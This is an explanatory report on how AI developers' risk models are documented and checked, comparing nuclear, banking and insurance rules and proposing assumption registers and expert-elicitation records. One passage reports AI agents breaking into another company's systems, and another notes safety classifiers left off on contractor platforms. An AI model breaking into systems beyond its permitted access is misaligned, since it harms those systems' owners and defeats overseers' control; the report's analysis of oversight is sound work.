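# Documentation and reproducibility requirements for proprietary AI risk models

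## AI risk models and what it means to reproduce one

An AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI model could lead to harm, with estimates of the likelihood and severity of that harm. The AI model is the trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot, and the risk model is a written analysis of that system, usually a document with tables and sometimes a supporting spreadsheet or code. Developers, the companies that build AI models, use these analyses to decide whether to release a new AI model and to defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first company-wide Risk Report in February 2026.

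The developer writes the risk model, runs most of the tests that feed it and holds most of the data, so an outsider who doubts the conclusion depends on what the developer recorded and is willing to share. A reviewer, meaning anyone who checks the risk model from outside the team that built it, might trace a figure to its source, rerun the calculation, or work out an answer from scratch. People tend to call all three "reproducing" the result, although each check needs different records and uncovers different mistakes.

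### The parts of a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. A scenario is a chain of events that leads from a hazard, such as an AI model's ability to write working malware, to a concrete harm. It should name the event that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the safeguards that may work or fail along the way, and the harm at the end. Estimation then assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. The scenario defines what is being estimated, and without the estimates it gives a company little help in choosing between release and delay.

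For the estimate itself, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three quantities: how often someone sets the chain of events in motion, how probable it is that the whole chain then runs to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. Where the danger is deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of people or groups who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. So, for one scenario:

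expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new AI model would add to the damage from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. The developer breaks the attack into steps and assigns each step a probability of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

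| Part of the risk model | Without AI | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that attempt the attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of spreading through it, once inside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of locking the data and forcing payment, once spread | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
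| Expected loss per year | $30 million | $67.5 million |

Without AI, 2,000 attempts a year succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, which gives 60 successful attacks. With the AI model, 3,000 attempts succeed with probability 0.045, which gives 135. The 75 additional attacks add $37.5 million in losses a year. That figure means little until the developer compares it with an acceptance threshold, the level of risk above which it (or a regulator) would not accept a release. If the threshold is $50 million of added loss a year, this AI model passes.

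Aviation has thresholds of this kind. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly lack such thresholds, because their safety frameworks set limits on what an AI model can do but don't quantify the resulting harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 9% for its risk modelling method, and its reviewers found minimal detail on how the company determines severity and probability.

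Many combined estimates are expressed in words. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk management standards recognise qualitative and semi-quantitative measures as well as numerical ones. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reviewer can examine and dispute the reasons for such a rating, but there may be no calculation to rerun.

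### Where the inputs come from, and why the result is proprietary

Estimates for the world without AI come mainly from incident data, which consist of records of past attacks, case studies and intelligence on criminal groups. These data are sparse even for common crimes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method developed by the research organisation SaferAI to nine kinds of cyberattack. They found that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, that victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

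To estimate the AI model's effect, developers rely on model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Touzet and colleagues insist that a test score is an input to a risk model, never its output. A score on hacking exercises does not establish how many criminals will use the AI model or how well their targets will defend themselves, so specialists have to use judgement to get from the score to a risk estimate. In the SaferAI studies, an expert takes one test task, assumes it is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimates how likely a criminal group with that AI model would be to complete a given step of the attack.

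SaferAI works largely from public material and publishes its estimates. A developer's own risk model can draw on material only the developer has, such as scores from unreleased AI models, logs of how customers use its service, measurements of how often its safeguards fail, and answers from experts it hired. The developer owns this material and can decide, within legal limits, who reads it, so an estimate that combines it is proprietary even if the developer publishes the estimate.

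### Tracing, recomputation and re-estimation

Tracing means following a number in the risk model back to its source and checking that the source supports it. In the ransomware example, a reviewer would expect to trace the 0.3 for getting into the network to a specific evaluation run, a specific expert panel, and the reasoning that connects them.

Recomputation means getting the same result from the developer's own inputs, code and settings. The reviewer takes the figures in the table as given and checks that they produce $37.5 million.

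In re-estimation, a reviewer independently produces a result using their own inputs or methods and compares it with the developer's. The reviewer might run new tests on the AI model, consult a different panel of experts, or redefine the scenario.

Scientists have argued over similar distinctions for years, with confusing vocabulary. The standard reference in the United States is the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that Congress directed the National Science Foundation to commission. Its committee defined reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", along with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defined replicability as "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has collected its own data. (The EU Code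 of Practice, a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, has a definition of reproducibility of its own.)

Recomputation is what the committee calls reproducibility. Re-estimation is closest to replicability but somewhat broader, since a reviewer may keep the developer's data and change only the method, or may replace a panel's opinions where no new data exist. The 2019 report has no term for tracing. The closest is an indirect assessment of reproducibility, which checks whether the data and code are available at all. Tracing goes further by also checking whether the source supports the number.

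### What each check can catch

A reviewer who traces the inputs can find a probability with no source, a test score from an earlier version of the AI model, or an expert's answer to a slightly different question. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is slight evidence, from one expert in one field, but it suggests that a knowledgeable reader who sees each number beside its justification can pick out bad ones. Tracing is the least demanding check for the reviewer, but it takes some work from the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that legal and other staff may have to review documents to remove personal data and out-of-scope material, which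 can slow the evaluation.

Recomputation exposes errors in the arithmetic and the code. Suppose the developer's program used the larger probability of getting into the network but left the number of attempts at its old value. It would count 90 successful attacks instead of 135 and put the added loss at $15 million. A reviewer who multiplied out the recorded inputs would see the mismatch, but rerunning the program would only repeat the error, as the National Academies committee pointed out. Rerunning does show whether the published figure came from the code and data that the developer claims to have used.

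Even this modest check often fails in ordinary science. The committee noted that several systematic attempts to reproduce computational results had failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had not recorded enough about their data, code and workflow. It also noted that proprietary and nonpublic data and code make transparency harder. When a calculation involves chance, as simulations do, a reviewer may have to accept results within an agreed range rather than an exact match.

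A risk model's results can be recomputed perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 report is an example. The company uses classifiers, automatic filters that stop its AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors rated and tested the models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". When the company searched the exchanges afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse. Rerunning the February analysis could not have exposed the gap, because the analysis left out the platforms. Tracing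 would also have been difficult, because the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off logging. A reviewer would have needed the raw transcripts, or would have had to think of asking which traffic bypassed the classifiers.

Re-estimation tests the assumptions themselves. In the ransomware example, if a second panel of experts puts the probability that attackers using the AI model get into the network at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and everything else stays the same, the attackers succeed 180 times a year. The expected loss is then $90 million, of which the AI model adds $60 million, which is over the threshold. The panels' disagreement over one probability reverses the decision, although neither calculation contains an arithmetical mistake.

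The SaferAI cyber study shows how far apart two honest estimates can be. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues put the same questions to nine human experts and to a panel of simulated experts that they created with a language model. The two panels broadly agreed on probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times larger. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. A gap between a developer's estimate and a reviewer's is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, and the 2019 committee took the same view of a single failed replication. If both sides have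 recorded their ranges and reasons, they can use the gap to find the input they disagree on.

Re-estimation takes time and people. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine, and one scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. The researchers estimated the commitment at weeks or months. Re-estimation also requires access, which reviewers do not always get. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main AI model involved.

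Goyal and colleagues also simulated audits in which they varied how much of an AI model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than seeing the internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but seeing the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off one output as another. Most of the systems they tested were small classifiers, so the results may not apply to a full risk model, but they suggest that a standard cannot set one level of access for every input.

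Even re-estimation may miss harmful scenarios that the developer left out. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the harmful events in frontier AI cannot all be listed in advance, because many have not happened and no one has thought of them. A reviewer who replaces every number but keeps the developer's list of scenarios will also keep its omissions.

### Who checks, and what developers withhold

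Three audiences read these records, each with different access. The public, including journalists and most academics, sees only what the developer publishes. These readers can judge whether the argument is coherent, and sometimes whether a quoted figure matches a public source, but they can rarely check anything else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the risk from AI models it uses only in-house if no outsider can test those models.

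Contracted reviewers see non-public material under an agreement with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report. It wrote two versions of its review, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated changes to the public version.

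Regulators rely on legal powers and are not chosen by the developer. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, developers that have signed the Code of Practice report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

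Developers give two reasons for withholding parts of a risk model. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without a public benefit to justify it. An attacker could learn from the full risk model, for instance, which step of an attack the AI model makes easiest or which safeguard fails most often. Rivals could use test results and training details to work out how a developer builds its products.

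The same passage can be both commercially valuable and essential to judging the risk. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between laboratories and evaluators, who said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

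## How much documentation is enough: nuclear, banking and insurance practice

Nuclear operators, banks and insurers also write their own risk models, and outsiders have to decide whether the records are good enough to rely on. The nuclear rules are the most detailed about what a company should keep and what it should hand over. The insurance rules have the clearest test of whether a record is sufficient. US bank regulators had a similar test for fifteen years but withdrew it in April 2026.

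### What a nuclear operator has to record

The risk model for a reactor is a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the events that could disturb the plant, such as a broken coolant pipe, trace what follows if each safety system works or fails, and estimate how often these sequences would damage the reactor core. The method is similar to the one in the ransomware example, but it models equipment failures instead of criminal attacks.

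*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, describes a PRA that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, would accept. In it, the NRC endorses, with some exceptions, a technical standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote together (the ASME/ANS standard). Operators can use another approach if they convince the NRC that it gives a sufficient basis for the agency's decision.

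The NRC wants documentation with enough information that "the results can easily be reproduced and justified". The operator has to cite its sources and be able to retrieve them. It has to describe its method for each part of the work, or cite an existing description, and report interim results so that a reader can trace the final figure. It also has to justify each assumption, identify the uncertain numbers and modelling choices in each part of the analysis, and assess how they affect the result.

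For reactors that are shut down or running at low power, the NRC requires documentation that "facilitates PRA applications, upgrades, and peer review". An engineer applying the PRA to a new decision, a successor upgrading it years later and a reviewer from another organisation must all be able to work from the same file without having met the people who wrote it.

Assumptions that may change the decision at hand deserve more attention than others, and the ASME/ANS standard calls them "key". In the ransomware example, the added loss would cross the $50 million threshold if the probability of getting into a network were about 0.36 instead of 0.3, so the assumed probability is key. If the threshold were $500 million, it would not be key, because the added loss would be only $195 million even if attackers always got in. A developer therefore can't identify its key assumptions until it has stated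 the decision and its threshold.

The standard also requires a peer review of the PRA, of later upgrades to it and of any newly developed method. Reviewers may not assess work that they did or supervised, and they should have experience doing that kind of analysis. They check the PRA against each of the standard's requirements. A requirement counts as unmet if an omission is systematic, but not if there are only a few isolated oversights. In both cases the operator has to correct the lapse, or show that it doesn't matter for the decision, and record what it did.

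Peer reviewers also walk through the plant to confirm that it matches the PRA's inputs, since the PRA has to represent the plant as built and operated. Someone who read only the documents would miss a pump that staff had moved. Anthropic's omission of its contractor platforms was the same type of fault. The equivalent check would have been to list every route by which people could reach the AI models and test the classifiers on each one. This would have had a fair chance of finding the gap if someone had put the contractor platforms on the list.

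### The archive and the submission

The NRC divides the documentation in two. Archival documentation stays with the operator, which must make it available for audit or inspection. Submittal documentation goes to the NRC with a request. Suppose an operator wants to test some of its valves less often and argues from its PRA that the added risk is small. The NRC covers such changes to the terms of a licence in another guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174. The two guides together divide the material roughly like this:

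| Operator keeps | Operator submits |
|---|---|
| Full documentation of the PRA, detailed enough for NRC staff to understand the basis of the results | Summary of the method, and how the operator adapted the PRA to this request |
| Peer review results, and why each requirement counts as met | How the operator resolved the findings that bear on the request |
| History of maintenance and upgrades | Plant changes that the PRA doesn't yet include, with an argument that they don't affect the result |
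| Details of the calculation | Key assumptions, with the peer reviewers' assessment of them |
| Results of monitoring after the change | What the operator will monitor, and its other commitments |

The operator keeps the analyses that support a licence change as lifetime quality records. It must hold the monitoring results on site for inspectors but doesn't have to report them.

NRC staff can ask for archived material whenever they need it to review a submission, but they do not expect to read the whole PRA each time. If peer reviewers have confirmed that the operator met the standard, the staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns, apart from any audit. They may also audit the report that closes out the peer reviewers' findings, or observe the people closing them out. The NRC still bases its decision on its own judgement of the entire application.

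The regulator can rely on a short submission because qualified peer reviewers from outside the modelling team have already worked through the full record, and the operator must include their view of its key assumptions. A rule that let the company keep the full record and file a summary, without requiring peer review, would give the regulator only what the company selected. The same risk applies to any AI rule that lets developers hold records until an authority asks for them, as the EU Code of Practice does for some of its documentation.

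If an operator falls short of a requirement in the standard, the NRC asks it to justify the shortfall with a sensitivity study. The operator varies the doubtful part of the analysis and shows that the accident sequences that matter to the decision stay the same. An operator that lacks confidence in its analysis can also limit the change to fewer components or phase it in slowly. If parts are missing from a PRA, the operator can offer a bounding analysis showing that the risk is probably no greater than some value. If none of this gives the NRC reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected, it will not approve the change.

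The rule for newly developed methods is stricter. If peer reviewers reject such a method, or even one serious finding remains open, the operator may not use it to support a licensing request unless it submits the method to the NRC for a decision.

### The test that bank regulators withdrew

Banks use models for tasks such as pricing loans, estimating losses and detecting money laundering. From 2011, US supervisors used a guidance letter, SR 11-7, to assess how banks managed these models. The letter called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions.

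On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that text. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in the Comptroller's handbook for examiners.

The documentation paragraph in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has two sentences. The first reads, "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management." The second gives examples of the benefits, such as continuity of operations and tracking recommendations and exceptions. Neither specifies who the documentation is for or how detailed it should be. Elsewhere, the guidance describes validation as including a written assessment of a model's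 design, assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data, so a bank that follows it will still produce substantial documentation.

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds an unexplained model must now link it to such a violation or practice before the missing explanation has any consequence.

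The agencies say that they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and that they want the effort to match the size of the bank and the importance of the model. This aim is reasonable, since a large bank may have many minor models that don't deserve a full file. But it doesn't explain why they also dropped the test for important models, when they could have exempted only the minor ones.

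The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, simple arithmetic such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that ran the ransomware table as a spreadsheet could argue that the guidance didn't cover it. KPMG reports that the agencies plan a request for information on AI models, including generative ones, so the scope may change.

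The agencies' advice on models bought from vendors is the most relevant to proprietary risk models. Even if a vendor withholds the code, data or method, the agencies say the bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. They recommend the same comparison when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. This works well for credit models, because the bank learns within a few years whether borrowers repay. Reviewers of an AI risk model for a catastrophe that has never happened have no such outcomes to compare, so secrecy about the method does more damage there than in banking.

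### The knowledgeable outsider in insurance

Solvency II, an EU regime, sets how much capital an insurer must hold to cover losses in bad years. An insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own risk model, which the rules call an internal model.

Article 243 of the regime's detailed rules (*General provisions*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority) requires documentation that would let "any independent knowledgeable third party" understand the design and operation of the model and reach a sound judgement on whether it complies with the law. The insurer must keep the documentation complete and up to date, and the model's outputs must be "capable of being reproduced" from the documentation and all of the inputs.

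The word "knowledgeable" determines how much detail is enough. The insurer doesn't have to write for the public, but it can't justify a gap by saying that its own staff know the answer. Whether a record is sufficient depends on what a competent outsider could do with it, so a supervisor could test the record by giving it to one.

The requirement about outputs may demand more than rerunning the insurer's software, because it could also mean rebuilding the calculation from the written description and the inputs. The wording does not specify which a supervisor should ask for, but the documentation has to be good enough for a rebuild.

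Article 244 sets the minimum content of the documentation. Insurers must justify every relevant assumption and explain how they chose it, including the inputs used, the criteria for judging it appropriate and its limitations. They must keep a directory of their data with the source, characteristics and use of each set. If they rely on someone else's model or data, they must record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. This last requirement would suit AI developers, who often choose among several test suites and rarely explain why.

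A separate article, *Circumstances under which the internal model does not work effectively*, requires insurers to consider the risks the model doesn't cover, the data they lack, and how sensitive the results are to the key assumptions. It requires a company to document the omissions it knows about, so it wouldn't have led Anthropic to document its contractor platforms.

Insurers also keep a record of changes to the internal model, with the reasons for each change. When a change has a material effect, they must compare the outputs before and after it for the same valuation date, the date on which they value their assets and liabilities. Using the same date separates the effect of the new method from changes in the business.

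If an insurer's records stop meeting these standards after approval, the directive's article on *Non-compliance of the internal model* requires it, without delay, either to present a plan to restore compliance within a reasonable time or to demonstrate that the failure has no material effect. If the insurer doesn't carry out the plan, the supervisor may order it to return to the standard formula. This can be expensive, because insurers usually build their own models in the hope of holding less capital than the formula requires.

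The UK wrote the directive's documentation article into its own rules in 2016. The *Documentation Standards* in the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook required a firm to outline the theory, assumptions, and mathematical and empirical basis of its model, and to say when the model doesn't work. The EU has since amended its detailed rules, and the law firm Ashurst expects the changes to apply from 30 January 2027. The title of the European Commission's amending regulation (2025) lists capital requirements, reporting and several other subjects, but not the documentation of internal models.

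### What each industry's test requires

Set against the checks that a reviewer might want to make, the rules compare as follows.

| | Nuclear (US) | Banking (US, since April 2026) | Insurance (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Yes, by peer reviewers and NRC staff | No stated test | Yes, by any independent knowledgeable third party |
| Tracing | Yes, through retrievable sources and interim results | No stated test | In part, through the data directory and the justified assumptions |
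| Recomputation | Yes | No stated test | Yes, from the documentation and inputs |
| Legal force | Guidance, but an alternative has to satisfy the NRC | Guidance, with no criticism for ignoring it | Binding law |
| If records fall short | Sensitivity study, a narrower change, or refusal | Nothing, unless it leads to unsafe practice or a breach of law | Plan to restore compliance, then the standard formula |

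A person can understand how a risk model works without being able to confirm any of its numbers, so the test of understanding in the original SR 11-7 would not have guaranteed tracing or recomputation. The nuclear rules are strongest on tracing, because NRC guidance calls for interim results as well as sources. With an insurer's data directory, a reader could find the right data set but not necessarily the particular figure.

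None of the three industries requires documentation that would let an outsider re-estimate the risk with different inputs or methods. Nuclear peer reviewers come closest, since they compare a plant's results with those of similar plants. Bank validators may benchmark one model against another. Both comparisons depend on having similar models or results, but AI developers publish few quantitative risk models.

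All of this describes what companies have to do, which is weaker evidence than proof that they do it.

### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks

A reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to change its licence, and an insurer needs its supervisor's approval to use its own model. No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, so sparse documentation does not by itself delay a release. Documentation rules lose much of their force without an approval requirement, and the new banking guidance suggests that they become advice a company is free to ignore.

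There is also no standard formula for harm from AI models, so a regulator couldn't require a developer to fall back on one. A standard could instead borrow the logic of the bounding analysis. If a developer can't document why it chose 0.3 for the chance of getting into a network, the reviewer could substitute the highest value experts consider plausible. At 0.4, the ransomware example fails its threshold. This would give the developer a reason to produce the evidence, but the experts would still have to agree on what is plausible.

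That agreement is often missing because the methods aren't settled. The NRC treats an assumption as credible when it has a sound technical basis that the relevant technical community would broadly accept. Few assumptions in AI risk models would meet that standard, given how far apart SaferAI's two panels were. By nuclear standards, almost every AI risk model is a newly developed method. A nuclear operator that develops a new method keeps a detailed description of its assumptions, scope, limitations, equations and data, and the reasons for choosing those data. Reviewers then examine the supporting material in detail, whereas an ordinary peer review only samples it. On this reasoning, an AI developer should have to record more than a nuclear operator does, because its reviewers can take less for granted.

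The NRC's history suggests that a regulator can set documentation rules before a field has accepted methods. The NRC adopted a policy of wider PRA use in 1995, and its 2004 plan let staff make decisions with the methods then available while the guidance caught up. It is now doing something similar for reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water. In August 2026 it announced a revised version of *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), a guide first issued in 2022 and still issued for trial use. A company can likewise write down its sources and reasons before anyone agrees on the right method. But the NRC can safely accept short submissions because it treats conformity with a standard as a substitute for reading the analysis, which an AI regulator can't yet do.

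The pace of AI development is harder to deal with. A reactor runs for decades, and its operator can use one well-reviewed PRA for many requests. Operators with the newer combined licences have to upgrade their PRAs every four years. AI developers release new models every few months and change their tests along the way, so a nuclear-style peer review might not finish before the next model is out. The insurers' rule on changes would help. A developer that revised its method could apply the old and new versions to the same AI model and report both results, and a reviewer would need to examine only the difference.

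Banks sometimes have to use a model before its validation is finished. The agencies allow this, but advise the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. A developer could do the same with an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not after publishing the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), because it cannot restrict or recall the copies.

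## Recording assumptions and expert judgements

Insurers have to justify every relevant assumption in their risk models, and nuclear operators have to identify the ones that could change a decision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that AI safety assessments often lack any systematic record of this kind. A developer's conclusion depends on assumptions about how the AI model behaves and whether its safeguards hold, and the whole assessment may fail if one of them is wrong. A reviewer can't tell what the conclusion covers unless the developer has declared those assumptions.

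Some of these assumptions are easy to miss. If testers try to make an AI model help with an attack and fail, the developer may report that the risk is low. But testers often can't tell whether they have brought out the model's full ability, so the developer is assuming that they did. A developer may also argue that a model is safe in a narrower setting than the one in which people will use it. Wisakanto and colleagues support their claim with earlier work and a critique of six current methods, including audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI model misbehave). They don't count how many published assessments have this fault, so their work doesn't show how common it is.

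One paper proposes that assessors keep a log of each path from a feature of the AI model to a harm. For each path, they record the key assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, their doubts and possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. The log is a spreadsheet that was still an alpha version in its first user tests when the paper appeared, so there is little evidence yet of how well a reviewer could work from it.

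The log is a good basis for an assumption register, a numbered list of every assumption in the risk model. But a reviewer also needs to know who approved each assumption, whether it raises or lowers the risk estimate, and what observation would show that it is wrong.

### The fields of an assumption register

In an invented case of invoice fraud, criminals pose as a supplier and email a company's accounts staff, asking them to send the next payment to a new bank account. The developer estimates that criminals without AI send 200,000 such emails a year and that staff believe 0.5% of them. In 60% of those cases, the staff phone the supplier before paying, and the call exposes the fraud. Each successful fraud costs $50,000. These estimates imply 400 successful frauds and a loss of $20 million a year.

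With the AI model, criminals send 300,000 emails and staff believe 1% of them. If staff still phone to check 60% of the time, 1,200 frauds succeed and the loss is $60 million. The AI model adds $40 million to the loss, which is under the developer's acceptance threshold of $50 million. One entry in the register might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and statement | A12. Staff phone the supplier about 60% of the fraudulent requests they believe, even when criminals used the AI model to write them. |
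| Where it enters the risk model | Probability of success, in the calculation with the AI model only |
| Evidence | Interviews with 12 accounts managers, who said their companies require the call however genuine the email looks. No test with AI-written emails. |
| Approved by | Head of risk modelling, 3 March 2026. A fraud investigator from outside the team disagreed; her objection is attached. |
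| Direction | Lowers the estimate, if convincing emails make staff skip the call |
| Effect if wrong | At 50%, the AI model adds $55 million instead of $40 million. The result crosses the threshold below about 53%. |
| What would overturn it | A test in which accounts staff phone about fewer than 53% of AI-written requests |

The statement should make a single claim. The developer uses the 60% for two assumptions, one about ordinary fraud and one about fraud with the AI model. A separate entry, A11, would cover ordinary fraud, and a survey of companies might support it. The same survey couldn't support A12 unless it also covered AI-written emails.

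Recording where an assumption enters the calculation prevents confusion between errors that look the same but change the result by different amounts. If the true share is 50% for all fraud, the loss without AI rises to $25 million and the loss with the AI model to $75 million, so the AI model adds $50 million. If the share is 50% only for AI-written emails, the AI model adds $55 million. Only the second result is over the threshold.

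A developer should describe weak evidence as weak. Twelve interviews with managers, for example, can show what the managers believe their staff do, but staff may act differently when they are busy. With the approver's name and any attached objection, a reviewer knows whom to question and why.

A reviewer can use the direction field to test a claim that the whole estimate is conservative, meaning it errs towards overstating the risk. If most of the important entries lower the estimate, the developer has to defend that claim.

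The last field needs an observation that someone could make. A test with accounts staff would settle A12, and the developer should record who will run it and by when. Police reports wouldn't settle it, because companies that phoned the supplier mostly avoided the fraud and don't appear in the reports.

### Attackers, pathways and uses left out

The fraud estimate also depends on decisions about scope. The developer has left out people with no history of fraud who might take it up because the AI model makes it easy, phone calls in which criminals use an AI-generated voice to pose as the supplier, and scams against private individuals. None of these appears as an input, so a reviewer who checks each input will not find them. The register should record each exclusion as an assumption, for example "only groups that already commit invoice fraud will send these emails".

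The developer can fill in the remaining fields with rough numbers. If 100 newcomers each sent 300 emails a year and did as well as the experienced groups, they would commit 120 more frauds. The AI model would then add $46 million in losses, still under the threshold, and the developer might conclude that newcomers don't matter. But if staff also phoned in 55% of cases with the AI model instead of 60%, the added loss would be about $54 million, although that error alone would bring it to only $47.5 million. The developer therefore has to test assumptions in combination, at least those that bring the result close to the threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise want the log to trace how uncertainties compound.

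A list of exclusions covers only what someone thought to exclude. To find more, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a classification of the AI model's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. In the fraud case, an assessor who reached "access to phone lines" would probably think of the voice calls. If the developer records the items it considered and dropped, a reviewer can see where it looked. The record should also include the level of detail, because the method allows either a quick pass over broad groups or a detailed one. The researchers acknowledge that their list of individual hazards is illustrative, so even a complete pass will miss some.

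A developer can also write a scope assumption as a claim of completeness, such as "our classifiers run on every platform through which people can reach the AI model", and record the list of platforms and an employee's name beside the claim. A single counterexample, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms, refutes the claim.

### Records of an expert panel

Since no data exist on how often staff will phone about AI-written emails, the developer may ask specialists to estimate it. The estimate is also an assumption, but it rests on opinions, so a reviewer needs to know how the developer obtained them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) gives detailed instructions for three methods, which Sahlin et al. (2024) also describe in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. In the Sheffield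 method, experts discuss the question until they agree on an answer. In Cooke's method, organisers weight each expert by performance on questions with known answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer in writing, read each other's anonymous answers and then answer again.

EFSA wants the technical record to be detailed enough that a reader could in principle rerun the process, for instance with new experts, and see what changes. That is re-estimation, so EFSA asks for more than the nuclear, banking or insurance rules require. It can ask for this more easily because it is a public body with a legal duty of transparency and no product to protect.

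Using the full procedure for every uncertain input would take too long. EFSA's solution is to make a quick estimate of each one, test which most affect the result, and use the full procedure only for those. A developer with a good register already has this ranking in the "effect if wrong" field. In the fraud case, A12 would qualify for the full procedure.

Organisers write down the expertise they need for an expert panel, and the criteria for judging it, before they choose anyone. Then they record how they searched, whom they contacted and who declined, because refusals can bias a panel. If a developer invited ten police investigators and ten bank employees, and only the bank employees accepted, the final list of names would look respectable without showing that every investigator had been lost from the panel.

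EFSA's record of what the experts read and heard includes the training, the background papers, the invitation letters and any clarifications. For an AI risk model, it should also include the evaluation results and demonstrations the developer showed the panel. Experts who had seen only the AI model's clumsiest emails would probably overestimate how often staff phone the supplier.

Organisers keep the exact final wording of each question, with any translations, and explain the substantial changes that experts asked for. In EFSA's worked example, experts estimate how many bacteria a consignment of poultry carries when it reaches the buyer. The question fixes the starting level, defines the buyer, specifies one randomly chosen journey, and requires experts to allow for differences between journeys as well as their own uncertainty about the average. Without that last instruction, some experts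 might have given a range for the average journey and others a much wider range for any single journey. The fraud question could be misread in a similar way. A12 counts only requests that staff believe, so an expert who considered all fraudulent emails, including the many that staff delete at once, would give a far lower share.

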